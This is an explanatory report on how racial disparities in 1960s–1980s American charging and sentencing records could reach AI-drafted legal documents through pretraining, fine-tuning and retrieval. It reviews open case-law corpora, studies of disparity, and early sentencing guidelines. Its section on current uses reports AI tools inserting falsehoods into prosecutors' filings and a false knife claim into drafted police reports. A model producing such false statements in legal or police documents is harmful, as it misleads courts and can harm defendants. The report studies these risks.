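# How racial bias in old criminal justice records can reach AI-generated legal material

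## Where do old criminal records enter AI used in legal work?

A language model is a program trained to continue text. If it is given a police report and asked for a charging memo, it will write one in the style of the legal text it was trained on. Police officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers in the United States now use such models in criminal cases. Much of the legal text available for training is decades old, and American records from the 1960s to 1980s contain large racial disparities in charging and sentencing. A model could reproduce those disparities in a document that a lawyer files today.

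That worry combines three claims: the old records are skewed, models produce skewed output, and the skew in the records causes the skew in the output. Each claim needs its own evidence. The first two could be true without the third, because a model can also learn racial associations from news stories, novels and web forums.

### One case and its paperwork

Suppose police in an American city arrest a man in 1975 for possessing heroin. The officers exercise the first discretion in the case when they choose whom to stop and whether to make an arrest. One of them then writes a report. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, such a report is generally the only written record of a significant encounter between police and a member of the public, and it can influence the decision to charge.

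The prosecutor decides whether to bring charges and which ones. The prosecutor could drop the man's case, send him to treatment, charge simple possession, or charge possession with intent to distribute, a much more serious offence that may rest on little more than the weight of the drugs. The formal charging document is a complaint, an information or, if a grand jury approves the charge, an indictment. The prosecutor's office may also have an internal memo weighing the evidence. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call prosecutors "the system's most powerful actors". They also report that state courts receive roughly 15 million new criminal cases a year, which leaves little time for each.

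Most convictions come from plea bargains. The prosecutor offers a lighter charge or a lighter sentence recommendation, and the defendant pleads guilty on a defence lawyer's advice. Pulvino and colleagues note that more than ninety percent of criminal convictions result from guilty pleas. These cases leave a plea agreement and a short court entry, but no trial testimony.

Before sentencing, a probation officer writes a presentence report, which describes the offence and the offender's background, including earlier convictions, work and family. In 1975 most American judges could choose almost any sentence up to a statutory maximum, and a parole board often decided when the offender was released. The court records the sentence in a brief judgment. If the defendant appeals, a higher court looks for legal errors and may publish an opinion explaining its ruling. But a defendant who pleads guilty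 gives up most grounds of appeal, so the typical case never gets that far.

### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a difference between racial groups in an outcome, such as a felony charge or a prison term, whatever its cause. Discrimination means treating people differently because of race when their cases are otherwise alike. Historical statistics usually show disparities, but readers often take them as proof of discrimination.

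As an invented example of the gap, suppose the prosecutor's office in the heroin case handled 200 such arrests in 1975, 100 of Black people and 100 of white people. It charged a felony if the person had a prior conviction and a misdemeanour otherwise. Sixty of the Black arrestees and thirty of the white arrestees had a prior conviction, so the felony rate was 60% for Black people and 30% for white people. Despite this large disparity, any two people with the same history got the same charge, so the prosecutors did not discriminate in this sense.

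This doesn't rule out racial bias in the system. If police had spent years searching Black residents more often than white residents who behaved the same way, the prior convictions would themselves be a product of discrimination, and the prosecutors' colour-blind rule would carry that discrimination into the charges. The felony rates alone don't show whether this happened. The data used to train a model to predict the charge would contain the same two-to-one difference either way.

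### Rows and opinions

Nearly every prosecution leaves an administrative record of the defendant's age, race, charge, plea and sentence. These records cover large numbers of ordinary cases in very few words. Appellate opinions discuss cases at length, but they cover a small, unrepresentative set in which somebody had a legal point worth contesting and the means to contest it. This is a form of selection bias, the distortion that arises because only some cases enter the record.

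Open legal text for training consists largely of opinions. The biggest source is Harvard Law School's Caselaw Access Project, which scanned the library's bound volumes of court decisions. According to the project's *What data do we have?*, the scans leave out most lower-court decisions, because courts did not officially publish them, and unpublished trial documents such as party filings, orders and exhibits. Dockets, the running records of individual lawsuits, remain mostly in courthouse file cabinets, according to Harvard Magazine. So a 1975 police report, a charging memo or a presentence report is probably absent from this text, except where a judge quoted or summarised it.

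Researchers measure racial disparities as rates, which they compute from rows of data. A published court opinion seldom contains a rate. It contains a narrative of the crime, a description of the defendant, and a ruling on what counted as suspicious or excessive. In the Texas criminal opinions in *LAMUS* (2026), a dataset that labels sentences by their role in the argument, 61.9% of sentences state facts. If old opinions do pass on racial patterns, they would do so mainly through the way they tell the story of the crime and the defendant.

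### Three routes into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes it as teaching a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large amount of unstructured text. After each error, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. A 1975 opinion upholding the search of a car might supply a few thousand of these predictions, out of a trillion or more. Its effect mixes with the effects of all the other documents, and Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's predictions back to its training documents is still an active area of research. The man's case file could enter the same way only if someone had scanned it and put it where a developer would collect it.

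Text from old opinions also appears in newer ones, because judges quote earlier rulings. *AutoLAW* (2021), a project on predicting which precedents a legal argument needs, counted 13.8 million citations of earlier cases in 1.7 million federal opinions, and 7.4 million of them came with a quoted passage. A model can therefore learn the wording of a 1975 ruling from a 2015 decision.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A labelled collection like *LAMUS*, which spans more than a century of Supreme Court opinions as well as the Texas cases, could be used to teach a model to identify facts and holdings. Fine-tuning is also the most likely way for case files to enter a model's training. A prosecutor's office could digitise its closed cases and train a model to predict, from the police report, the charge the office brought. A few thousand files would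 influence the model far more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The recorded charges would be the labels, meaning the outcomes the model learns to predict, so the labels would contain any disparity in the office's past charging.

In retrieval, a system looks up documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The model's internal numbers don't change. If a prosecutor asks whether a search was lawful, the system finds the 1975 opinion because later courts still follow it, and the model drafts a paragraph using that opinion. With retrieval, the user can at least see the source and check its date. Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard law professor who helped lead the scanning project, told Harvard Magazine that models could use the collection "either as a training set or as a referential database", which covers both pretraining and retrieval.

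### How large and how old the open collections are

The Harvard scans contain about 40 million pages from about 40,000 volumes. With later additions, the Caselaw Access Project covers officially published state and federal decisions from 1658 to 2020. Of its 6.7 million opinions, *AutoLAW* used the 1.7 million federal ones. Nearly all the rest come from state courts, which handle most American criminal cases. The full collection became public in March 2024.

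The other main source is CourtListener, a database that the nonprofit Free Law Project maintains. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes it as drawing on federal and state courts and offering its raw data for bulk download. In 2017 the project also finished collecting about 3.4 million orders and opinions from federal trial and bankruptcy courts, in cases dating back to 1960 (Lissner, 2017, *We Have Every Free PACER Opinion on CourtListener.com*). Few of those documents are likely to be that old, since electronic court filing came decades later.

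Both sources are part of the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text that Kandpal and colleagues built for pretraining. The collection also includes other kinds of text found in the Pile of Law, an earlier legal dataset. After filtering, the case law came to 6.7 million documents and 77 gigabytes. The team then trained two models, both named Comma, on a weighted mixture of the collection's sources. Case law supplied 19.4 billion tokens, or 1.9%, of the basic mixture. The team used it once per pass, while repeating many other sources six times, and left it out of the final stage of training, which used only text judged to be of high quality. They replaced e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but describe no step to remove names or references to race.

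Court opinions probably influence a legal memo more than their 1.9% share suggests, because a model generating legal prose draws heavily on the text that most resembles it.

How much of this material dates from 1960 to 1989? Kandpal and colleagues give no figure, and they omit the Harvard cases from their chart of document dates because they lacked reliable dates for them. The dates do exist at the source, where the Caselaw Access Project had people check them, so a developer could count. Short of a count, a rough estimate is possible. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When Common Law Ages*, studied 3,976,542 American opinions from 1800 to 2000 and found that the cumulative number of cases grew as the population raised to the power 1.74. When the population doubled, the stock of cases rose about 3.3 times. The census counted 179 million people in 1960, 249 million in 1990 and 281 million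 in 2000, which gives

(249^1.74 − 179^1.74) / 281^1.74 ≈ 0.35

or about 35% of all opinions issued up to 2000. For a collection that runs to 2020 the share would be lower. The US Supreme Court's opinions offer a loose check: about 26% of their words since the 1790s come from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. Somewhere between a quarter and a third seems plausible for case law as a whole, though a smooth curve fitted to two centuries can be well off for any thirty years of them.

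Criminal cases may not follow the general pattern. *From Punishment to Protection* (2026) examines 60,470 juvenile justice opinions from 1970 to 2025, of which 11.6% date from the 1970s. However, the researchers queried CourtListener in time slices so that no busy period would dominate. The share of older opinions should also shrink as collections add recent ones. In April 2026 the Free Law Project announced that it would digitise millions of pages of opinions from 2018 onwards, according to Legaltech News' *Free Law Project Announces Initiative to Add Digitized Scans of Case Law* (2026).

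### What lawyers and police use the models for

*AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four cases over two months in autumn 2025, after using generative AI to write or proofread them. In August 2026, an appeals court appointed a judge to consider sanctions. One former prosecutor said in a sworn declaration that a supervisor had urged staff to use AI when the office had no policy or training for it. The errors had no reported connection with race, but they show that a lawyer's review can fail to catch a model's mistakes before filing.

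Other offices use AI only for earlier steps. The district attorney of Salt Lake County told KSL in October 2026 that the office uses AI to search body-camera footage and do legal research, but not to write motions (*Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*). Vendors also offer tools that help draft legal documents. Pulvino and colleagues, who had a ChatGPT model write over 140,000 legal memos to test how it would handle charging, describe one product that prepares "a first draft of potential charges" and another that helps write sentencing memoranda.

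In Ventura County, California, both the public defender's office and the district attorney's office use AI, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (November 2026).

Police use AI mainly to write reports. An officer types in facts, answers a spoken interview or uploads a body-camera recording, then checks and signs the AI's draft. The check is a weak point. The Federation of American Scientists describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prepared reports but missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text, and the experiment did not involve live police work. Prosecutors have begun to react. Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that prosecutors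 in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI use in written narratives.

There is less evidence about judges' use of AI. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System* lists summarising court documents as a current use but does not specify who reads the summaries. In July 2025, Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan praised an analysis of a hard constitutional question by Claude, Anthropic's model. Pulvino and colleagues trace that analysis to a lawyer's experiment, so it is not evidence that judges draft with such tools.

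### What vendors do not disclose

The Common Pile is unusual because anyone can inspect it. The Federation of American Scientists says companies that sell report-writing tools to police are "rarely transparent about their training data sources". Many specialised legal products run on other firms' general-purpose models, so even the vendor may not know what went into pretraining. Pulvino and colleagues can only infer what such training data contain, but they suspect that writing from the prosecution side, such as police reports and press releases, outweighs writing from the defence, whose lawyers have good reason to keep their clients out of the news.

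Outsiders don't know how much pre-1990 case law a typical commercial tool's underlying model was trained on, whether the vendor fine-tuned it on any office's closed files, or which database the tool searches. Published opinions from 1975 are free and easy to download in bulk, so large models have probably trained on some of them. Outsiders have no similar basis for guessing whether models have trained on charging files from 1975, and only a vendor or a prosecutor's office could confirm it.

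## What racial disparities do records from the 1960s to 1980s contain?

In 1979, American state prisons held 493 of every 100,000 Black residents and 72 of every 100,000 white residents, a ratio of almost seven to one. Among men in their twenties, the rates were 3,068 for Black men and 425 for white men, so about one in 33 Black men of that age was in a state prison on any given day. Blumstein (1982), in *On the Racial Disproportionality of United States' Prison Populations*, computed these rates from a national survey of prisoners and the census.

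Researchers of the time agreed that the racial disparity was huge but disagreed about its cause. It could have come from differences in crime, from policing, or from the decisions of prosecutors, judges and juries. This was hard to settle because courts recorded so little about the reasons for their decisions.

### Sentencing with few written reasons

For most of the period, judges could choose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum. They rarely had to write down their reasons, and appeals courts seldom reconsidered the sentence. So a burglary file from 1970 will usually show the sentence but not why another burglar received a lighter one.

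Juries had similar freedom in capital cases. In 1968, lawyers for William Maxwell, a Black man sentenced to death in Arkansas for raping a white woman, asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. In *Maxwell v. Bishop Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Greenberg, Nabrit and colleagues (1968) objected that Arkansas juries chose between life and death without any standards. The jury also decided guilt and punishment at the same time, so there was no separate hearing for evidence about the sentence.

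In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then imposed it. *Rebutting the Myths About Race and the Death Penalty* (2012), an article sceptical of many claims of racial bias, accepts that a concern with race lay "between the lines" of the justices' opinions. In 1973, Georgia passed a new law that let juries consider a death sentence only if they found at least one listed aggravating circumstance, such as the killing of a police officer.

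Legislatures later limited judges' discretion over prison terms too, partly through mandatory minimums, which are the shortest sentences a judge may impose. The best-known example is the federal Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986. It set a five-year minimum for trafficking in at least 5 grams of crack cocaine or 500 grams of powder cocaine, and a ten-year minimum for at least 50 grams of crack or 5 kilograms of powder. Each minimum took 100 times as much powder as crack to trigger.

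A judge who applied this rule evenly didn't discriminate in the sense used here, because a white and a Black defendant with 5 grams of crack faced the same minimum. But most people sentenced for crack in federal courts were Black, so the way the rule defined the offence produced a large disparity. The rule also moved discretion from the judge to the prosecutor, whose choice of charge now largely determined the sentence. It applied only in federal courts and only in the last few years of the period, so a state drug file from 1975 reflects the older system.

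### Death sentences for rape in the South

States could impose the death penalty for the rape of an adult woman until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1977. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang led a study of how southern courts had used that power. According to *David Baldus and the Legacy of McCleskey v. Kemp*, the study sampled some 3,000 rape convictions from 1945 to 1965 in selected counties of eleven southern states. Black men in the sample were seven times more likely than white men to be sentenced to death. When the convicted man was Black and the victim was white, a death sentence was eighteen times as likely as in all the other cases taken together.

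Wolfgang's team checked whether a range of nonracial circumstances could explain the racial pattern in death sentences. Only one, whether the man had committed another felony at the same time, was strongly related to death sentences, and it did not explain the pattern. In *Race, Judicial Discretion, and the Death Penalty*, Wolfgang and Riedel (1973) concluded that the pattern resulted from racial discrimination.

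That conclusion is hard to avoid for the South as a whole. Only a very strong hidden factor could otherwise explain a gap of eighteen to one, and the researchers had looked for such a factor. The data were much weaker for any single place. When Maxwell's lawyers used the study in court, the judges wanted evidence of the same pattern in the county where he was tried, but Greenberg and colleagues pointed out that the county had too few cases to establish any pattern. The sample also ends in 1965, so most of it predates the period covered here.

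### Murder cases in Georgia

The best-known study of the 1970s is the work of David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth on over 2,000 Georgia murder cases. Their paper *Comparative Review of Death Sentences* (1983) describes one set of 594 defendants sentenced for murder under the state's 1973 law. They combined files from the state supreme court, prison department, parole board and vital records office, and sent questionnaires to the lawyers where the files lacked information. For each case they recorded more than 200 factors that might have made a death sentence more or less likely.

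Georgia prosecutors had great power over who could be sentenced to death. Juries considered death only at a separate penalty trial, and in practice none took place unless the prosecutor sought one. Otherwise, a convicted murderer automatically got life. Of the 594 defendants, 190 had a penalty trial and 100 received a death sentence.

The raw figures for the full study appear in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Black prisoner's challenge to his death sentence.

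| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Defendant received a death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Among cases with white victims, Black defendants were nearly three times as likely as white defendants to be sentenced to death. Most of that gap seems to come from prosecutors' decisions about when to seek death, which they did 2.2 times as often against Black defendants. If both columns describe the same cases, prosecutors who sought a death sentence obtained it against about 31% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants, a much smaller difference.

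These raw figures don't account for differences between the crimes, so Baldus used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After controlling for 39 nonracial factors, he found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The defendant's race made little difference on average, with a multiplier of 1.1.

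The Court's phrase "4.3 times as likely" probably overstates the result. Phillips and Marceau's *Whom the State Kills* gives the estimate as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a death sentence divided by the chance of avoiding one. A ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of chances. In cases of medium severity, which included McCleskey's, another of Baldus's models put the death-sentencing rate at 34.4% with white victims and 14.4% with Black victims. The first rate is 2.4 times the second, but the odds are 3.1 times as high.

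Baldus testified that race mattered most in this middle range. In the most aggravated cases, nearly everyone agreed on a death sentence and the racial effect disappeared. The Texas Observer (1988) reprinted part of a dissent in McCleskey's case, which said that almost six in ten comparable defendants in the middle range would not have been sentenced to death if their victims had been Black.

The federal trial judge in the case distrusted the data and thought the questionnaires missed much of what made one killing worse than another. When the researchers added 20 factors to their largest model, which had 230, the statistical significance of race fell sharply. The 4.3 figure came from the smaller model, which showed the greatest racial disparity. The judge also complained that even the largest model failed to predict the outcome in half the cases.

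A model can estimate the average effect of a factor well and still predict individual cases badly, so the complaint about prediction is weak. The instability matters more, because race was correlated with many of the other factors. The data could not cleanly separate their effects, and the exact multiplier is uncertain. The higher courts assumed that the study was statistically valid without resolving this problem, and the U.S. Supreme Court added that such a study can show only a risk that race entered into some decisions.

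Later work followed the same defendants to the end of their cases. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds Staggering Race-of-Victim Disparities in Georgia Executions*, Georgia executed 22 of 972 defendants who had killed a white victim and 2 of 1,503 who had killed a Black victim. The first rate is 17 times the second, but one more execution in the second group would have lowered the ratio to about 11.

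### Charging and sentencing in ordinary cases

Evidence on charging is scarcer than evidence on sentencing, and much of it also concerns murder. Bright (1995) cites figures from Bay County, Florida, where prosecutors were four times more likely to charge first-degree murder when the victim was white. Defence lawyers offered these figures in a capital case, but the Florida courts refused to hold a hearing on them, so no court tested them.

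The main study of ordinary felonies is Petersilia's *Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (1983), a report from the research organisation RAND. It used California computer records that tracked adult felony arrests through to release or sentencing, for cases that ended in 1980. It also used a 1978 survey of about 1,400 male prisoners in California, Michigan and Texas, which the researchers checked against official records.

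In the California figures, white arrestees were the most likely to be charged, so the disparities in these records don't all run in the same direction. Police and prosecutors released 32% of Black arrestees without charges, compared with 27% of Hispanic and 20% of white arrestees. Prosecutors filed felony charges against 38% of white arrestees and 35% of each of the other two groups. Petersilia also ran a regression on 6,652 Los Angeles robbery defendants and found that white arrestees were still more likely to face charges after controlling for prior record and other factors.

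These numbers could mean that prosecutors were lenient towards Black suspects, or that police arrested Black suspects on weaker evidence and prosecutors then had to drop the cases. Petersilia thought problems with evidence were the more likely reason. Police had arrested a slightly larger share of white suspects on a warrant, which requires about as much evidence as a charge does. Witnesses also had more trouble identifying minority suspects, and victims who knew the suspect often withdrew. But the study could not establish the reason, and a researcher who looked only at charging decisions could not tell which explanation was right.

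After conviction, the disparity reversed. In the Los Angeles sample, conviction rates were similar, but 4% more Black defendants than white or Hispanic defendants went to prison. In the three-state survey, minority prisoners had received longer sentences than white prisoners of similar age, offence and prior record. Black prisoners' sentences were 7.2 months longer in Michigan, 3.7 in Texas and 1.4 in California. Hispanic prisoners' sentences were 6.5 months longer in California and 2.0 in Texas. Only the differences for Black prisoners in Michigan and Hispanic prisoners in California were statistically significant, so the others could be due to chance.

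Plea bargaining may explain some of this. In California, 92% of convictions of white defendants came from plea bargains, compared with 85% for Black defendants. Defendants convicted by a jury tended to get harsher sentences.

The presentence report is another possible cause. Petersilia cites research in which judges followed the probation officer's recommendation in 80% of cases. Officials used details in these reports, such as work history and education, to guess whether a person would offend again. Unemployment counted against defendants, and Black defendants were more likely to be unemployed. An officer who never considered race could therefore still recommend longer sentences for Black defendants on average.

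Parole boards could increase the disparity or remove it. Texas reviewed each prisoner's full personal and economic background, and Black and Hispanic prisoners there served appreciably more time than their sentences alone would explain. Michigan used a formula based mainly on juvenile record, the violence of the crime and behaviour in prison. Black prisoners there had longer sentences than white prisoners but served about as long. This suggests that the information boards used mattered, although the two states differed in many other ways.

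Petersilia found no evidence that widespread and consistent racial prejudice caused these differences, and attributed them to procedures that officials had adopted without checking whether they affected racial groups differently.

### How much do arrests explain?

Blumstein reasoned that if race made no difference to anything that happened after arrest, the Black share of prisoners serving time for a given crime should equal the Black share of people arrested for it.

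Blumstein calculated the expected share of Black prisoners one crime at a time. In 1974, Black people made up 59.0% of Black and white adults arrested for murder or attempted murder, and 13.8% of state prisoners were serving time for those crimes. Black people imprisoned for those crimes would therefore be expected to make up 59.0% of that 13.8%, or 8.1% of all prisoners. Blumstein did the same for ten other groups of offences and added up the results. The expected Black share of the prison population was 42.7%, while the actual share was 48.3%.

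To compare these figures, Blumstein divided the expected ratio of Black to white incarceration rates by the actual ratio. With R as the expected Black percentage and Q as the actual one, this is

R(100 − Q) / ((100 − R)Q) = (42.7 × 51.7) / (57.3 × 48.3) ≈ 0.80

Differences in arrests could account for 80% of the racial disparity in imprisonment. The remaining 20% amounted to about 10,500 prisoners. Blumstein did not attribute all of it to discrimination, since Black defendants might have had longer criminal records or committed more serious versions of the same crime.

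In the 1979 figures, the share of the disparity that arrests did not explain was 2.8% for homicide, 15.6% for robbery, 33.1% for burglary and 48.9% for drug offences. This share was larger for less serious crimes, where officials had more discretion. Similarly, the racial effect in Georgia was largest in the middle range of murders. The 80% average therefore overstates how much of the disparity arrests explain in drug cases like the heroin case in the previous section.

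Kleck (1981), in *Racial Discrimination in Criminal Sentencing*, also found little discrimination in sentencing outside particular settings. Kleck re-examined published sentencing studies, along with execution rates from 1930 to 1967 and death-sentencing rates from 1960 to 1978. Outside the South, Black people who committed homicide had been less likely than white people who did to be sentenced to death or executed. The main exception was rape, which accounted for 11% of executions and where Kleck found discrimination against Black men with white victims.

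Kleck's homicide result is compatible with the Georgia study because most killers are of the same race as their victims. If courts punish the killing of Black people less severely, Black defendants will on average get lighter sentences, and this leniency itself discriminates against Black victims. Blumstein made the same point about rape cases in one city, where lenient treatment of Black men with Black victims roughly cancelled out the harsh treatment of Black men with white victims. The average effect can therefore be small even when both of these effects are large.

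Critics of both analyses can reply that arrests and prior records also depend on officials' discretion, as the prior convictions could have in the invented example of 200 heroin arrests. A researcher who holds prior record constant treats it as a neutral fact about the defendant. Blumstein acknowledged that longer records might reflect the effects of earlier discrimination, and that heavier patrols in poor areas could raise Black arrest rates for minor offences.

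Arrest records for serious violent crime can be checked against victims' accounts. Robbery victims usually see the robber, and a 1974 national survey asked victims about the offender's race. Victims described 62% of robbers as Black, the same as the Black share of robbery arrests. The two sources matched less closely for aggravated assault, where Black people made up 41% of arrests but 30% of the offenders victims described. For rape, the figures were 48% and 39%.

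No such check exists for drug sales, because the buyer doesn't report the crime. The prisoners in Petersilia's survey said that fewer than 1% of their drug sales had led to an arrest. When so few sales lead to an arrest, the racial make-up of the people arrested depends heavily on where police choose to look. For most crimes, though, minority prisoners in the survey were no more likely than white prisoners to be arrested for a given offence. Personal robbery was an exception. Everyone in the survey was already in prison, so the results are weak evidence about offenders whom the police never caught.

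Another limitation of the arrest method is that it treats the severity of punishment for each type of crime as given. If the tables had listed crack as a separate offence after 1986, the method would have attributed the effect of the 100-to-1 rule to arrests.

The critics have the better case on drugs and minor property crime, and Blumstein on robbery and homicide. Neither side's evidence supports a single figure for how much discrimination the records contain.

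### What the files leave out

Many of these disagreements persist because the files lack the facts that would settle them. Most collections begin at conviction. The 594 Georgia defendants had all been sentenced for murder, and prison surveys miss everyone whom prosecutors or judges released. Petersilia could see that nearly a third of Black arrestees were released without charges only because California's file, unusually, began at arrest. Dismissed cases could show whether police had arrested people on weak evidence, and their absence can also distort a model trained on the remaining files.

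National arrest figures were also incomplete because police departments reported voluntarily. The departments that reported covered 125 million people in 1974 and 206 million in 1978. Blumstein suspected that those that joined late served mostly white communities. If so, the change in which departments reported caused part of the apparent change in the racial make-up of arrests over the decade.

Records from this period contain little information about plea bargains. In some cases, the Georgia data did not show whether the prosecutor had offered one. This gap can hide a disparity as well as leave it unexplained. Suppose two men are each charged with selling drugs, and the prosecutor lets only the white man plead guilty to possession. If each then gets the usual sentence for his conviction, a study that compares people convicted of the same offence will find no disparity, because the unequal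 treatment happened before conviction and the final record shows two different crimes.

The victim's race is missing from arrest and prison tables, and the Georgia researchers could not always find it when a case had several victims. Without it, the disparity can appear reversed. In the Georgia study, 7% of white defendants and 4% of Black defendants received a death sentence, so someone with only those two numbers would conclude that the system favoured Black defendants. The percentages in the table above imply that only about one in seven Black defendants had a white victim, so the 22% death-sentencing rate in those cases has little weight in the overall rate for Black defendants.

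Georgia's records also left out reasons for mercy. The state supreme court had to compare each death sentence it reviewed with similar cases, and an assistant summarized more than 700 cases for this purpose. Baldus and colleagues found that the assistant's policy was not to include every mitigating circumstance. The court's opinions usually discussed such circumstances only to explain why they did not prevent a death sentence. This biases published opinions toward harshness, and they are the kind of record most likely to have entered a language model's training data.

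Finally, many records of the period counted Hispanic people as white. In the 1974 prison survey, Black and white prisoners made up 98% of all state prisoners, so few could have been counted separately as Hispanic. Researchers can't use those tables to find a disparity between Hispanic and white defendants, though Petersilia found one in California, where the data separated the two groups.

Mixing old and new categories creates a different error. In an invented state, police arrest 40 Black, 40 non-Hispanic white and 20 Hispanic people, and all of them go to prison, so nothing unequal happens after arrest. But if the Hispanic people are counted as white in the arrest table and listed separately in the prison table, the ratio of Black to white people is 40 to 60 among arrests and 40 to 40 in prison. Under Blumstein's method, arrests would then appear to explain only 67% of the disparity, when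 the true figure is 100%.

The National Research Council's *America Becoming* (2001) gives the Black incarceration rate in 1999 as 8.2 times the rate for non-Hispanic white people. The ratio for 1979 was 6.9, but that figure appears to count most Hispanic prisoners as white, and it leaves out federal prisons, so the two ratios don't by themselves show that the disparity grew. When a National Academy of Sciences study reported that arrests explained a low and falling share of the prison disparity, Beck and Blumstein responded in *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons* (2017) with a new measure that accounted for Hispanic arrestees not identified as Hispanic in police figures.

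## What happened when earlier sentencing tools were built from past cases?

In the 1970s, a few American courts began using their past sentences to write recommendations, called sentencing guidelines, for future ones. Descriptive guidelines recommend what judges have usually done in similar cases, while prescriptive guidelines recommend what their drafters think judges should do, even if that departs from past practice. A language model fine-tuned on a prosecutor's old files would resemble a descriptive guideline, because the training adjusts it to match the decisions recorded in those files.

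### Denver's summary of past sentences

Denver was one of two test sites for a guidelines project that began in 1974. In *Sentencing Guidelines*, Wilkins, Kress and colleagues (1978) assumed that judges who decide one case at a time gradually build up a shared policy, even if nobody writes it down. To find that policy, the researchers drew a random sample of 200 Denver sentencing decisions and tried to collect 205 facts about each.

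They then used regression to see which facts best predicted the sentence. Fourteen facts, which did not include race, explained 53% of the variation in Denver's sentences, and six of them explained 50% by themselves. The six were the number of offences, their seriousness, the use of a weapon, previous incarcerations, whether the offender was already under supervision such as probation, and how long the offender had held a job.

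The researchers turned these findings into a grid, with a score for the crime on one axis and a score for the offender on the other. The cell where the two scores met gave the recommended sentence. In one trial version, offenders improved their score by a point with at least three months of half-time work or school. Judges could depart from the grid but were supposed to give written reasons. Anthony Critelli, the Iowa judge who chaired the project's steering committee, thought of the recommended sentence as an average of the decisions a court's judges would have reached.

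An average can reduce the differences between a harsh judge and a lenient one, but it preserves any habit that most judges share. If Denver's judges tended to imprison unemployed people, the grid could disadvantage Black defendants in the same way as the presentence reports Petersilia described. It would also present employment as a factor to judges who had never paid attention to it.

Wilkins and colleagues saw part of this problem. They debated whether a poor school record should count against someone forever, and whether using marital status would be unfair to single people. They decided to describe current practice first and leave the moral questions for later. They relied on employment partly because the files recorded it more often than other signs of a stable life and because earlier research had found it less closely tied to social class.

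Nearly a quarter of the 205 facts were missing from more than 25% of cases, and the judges discovered they had often lacked information they thought they were using. The published Denver equation is based on only 120 of the 200 cases. Hewitt and Little (1981), in *Examining the Research Underlying the Sentencing Guidelines Concept in Denver, Colorado*, later found serious methodological weaknesses in the research.

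When the researchers tested their draft models on 100 new cases, the models matched the judge's decision about whether to incarcerate roughly 80% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds because incarceration was relatively uncommon. If 70% of defendants avoided it, for instance, recommending probation for everyone would have been right 70% of the time.

Once the guidelines were in use, judges' decisions again matched them in about 80% of cases. According to *Compliance with Sentencing Guidelines*, it is unclear whether judges were following the guidelines or would have made the same decisions without them. A prosecutor's office would face the same uncertainty if it counted how often its lawyers accepted a model's suggested charge.

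### Minnesota's choice to prescribe

Minnesota's legislature created the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission in 1978 and told it to take current practice into "substantial consideration". The commission studied 2,339 people with felony convictions and 847 people leaving prison, but decided not to copy what it found. In its *Report to the Legislature* (1980), the commission doubted that a whole state had one customary practice to copy and pointed out that sentences depend on prosecutors and plea negotiations as well as judges.

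Minnesota's guidelines also used a grid, with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and criminal history on the other. To set the seriousness levels, the commissioners sorted 104 cards, each describing a felony, from most to least serious and argued over the order until they agreed.

Minnesota's commission left out education, marital status, employment and similar facts because they were highly correlated with race and income. The choice was fairly easy because its research had found that these facts had little association with the state's sentences, except for whether the person had a job at the time of sentencing. The commission excluded that too, and told judges not to use employment, education, living arrangements or marital status to justify departing from the recommended sentence. Denver had awarded points for the same kind of information.

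The commission also changed who should go to prison, recommending it for nearly everyone convicted of a serious violent crime and recommending probation or local jail for most minor property offenders. Among offenders in the 1978 data with a serious current offence and a short criminal record, 67% of Black offenders and 52% of white offenders had gone to prison. The new grid recommended prison for everyone in this group. If judges complied, the gap would shrink mainly because more white offenders went to prison, with no benefit to the Black offenders already going there.

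The commission expected the overall imprisonment rate for each racial group to change very little, and Black people to remain about 16% of the state's prisoners. One likely reason is that the grid still relied on criminal history, which can reflect earlier policing. The grid also counted some juvenile offences, although the commission knew that juvenile information in presentence reports sometimes came only from local officials' memories. To limit that problem, the commission proposed a law giving courts access to official juvenile records.

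Evidence about what followed is mixed. The commission later reported that sentencing was racially neutral, but Moore and Miethe, in *Regulated and Unregulated Sentencing Decisions*, objected that its analysis controlled only for offence seriousness, prior convictions and jurisdiction. *Sentencing and Unwarranted Disparity* (1994) measured variation in sentencing that the legally permitted factors could not explain. In decisions about whether to imprison, this variation fell at first and then gradually rose back towards its earlier level. The measure covers every kind of inconsistency, so it doesn't show whether racial disparities also fell and then rose.

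### The federal guidelines of 1987

The federal guidelines combined the two approaches. The U.S. Sentencing Commission analysed about 10,000 presentence reports to estimate the average time people had served for each type of crime, and how details such as a weapon or the amount stolen had changed it. It used these estimates as its starting point.

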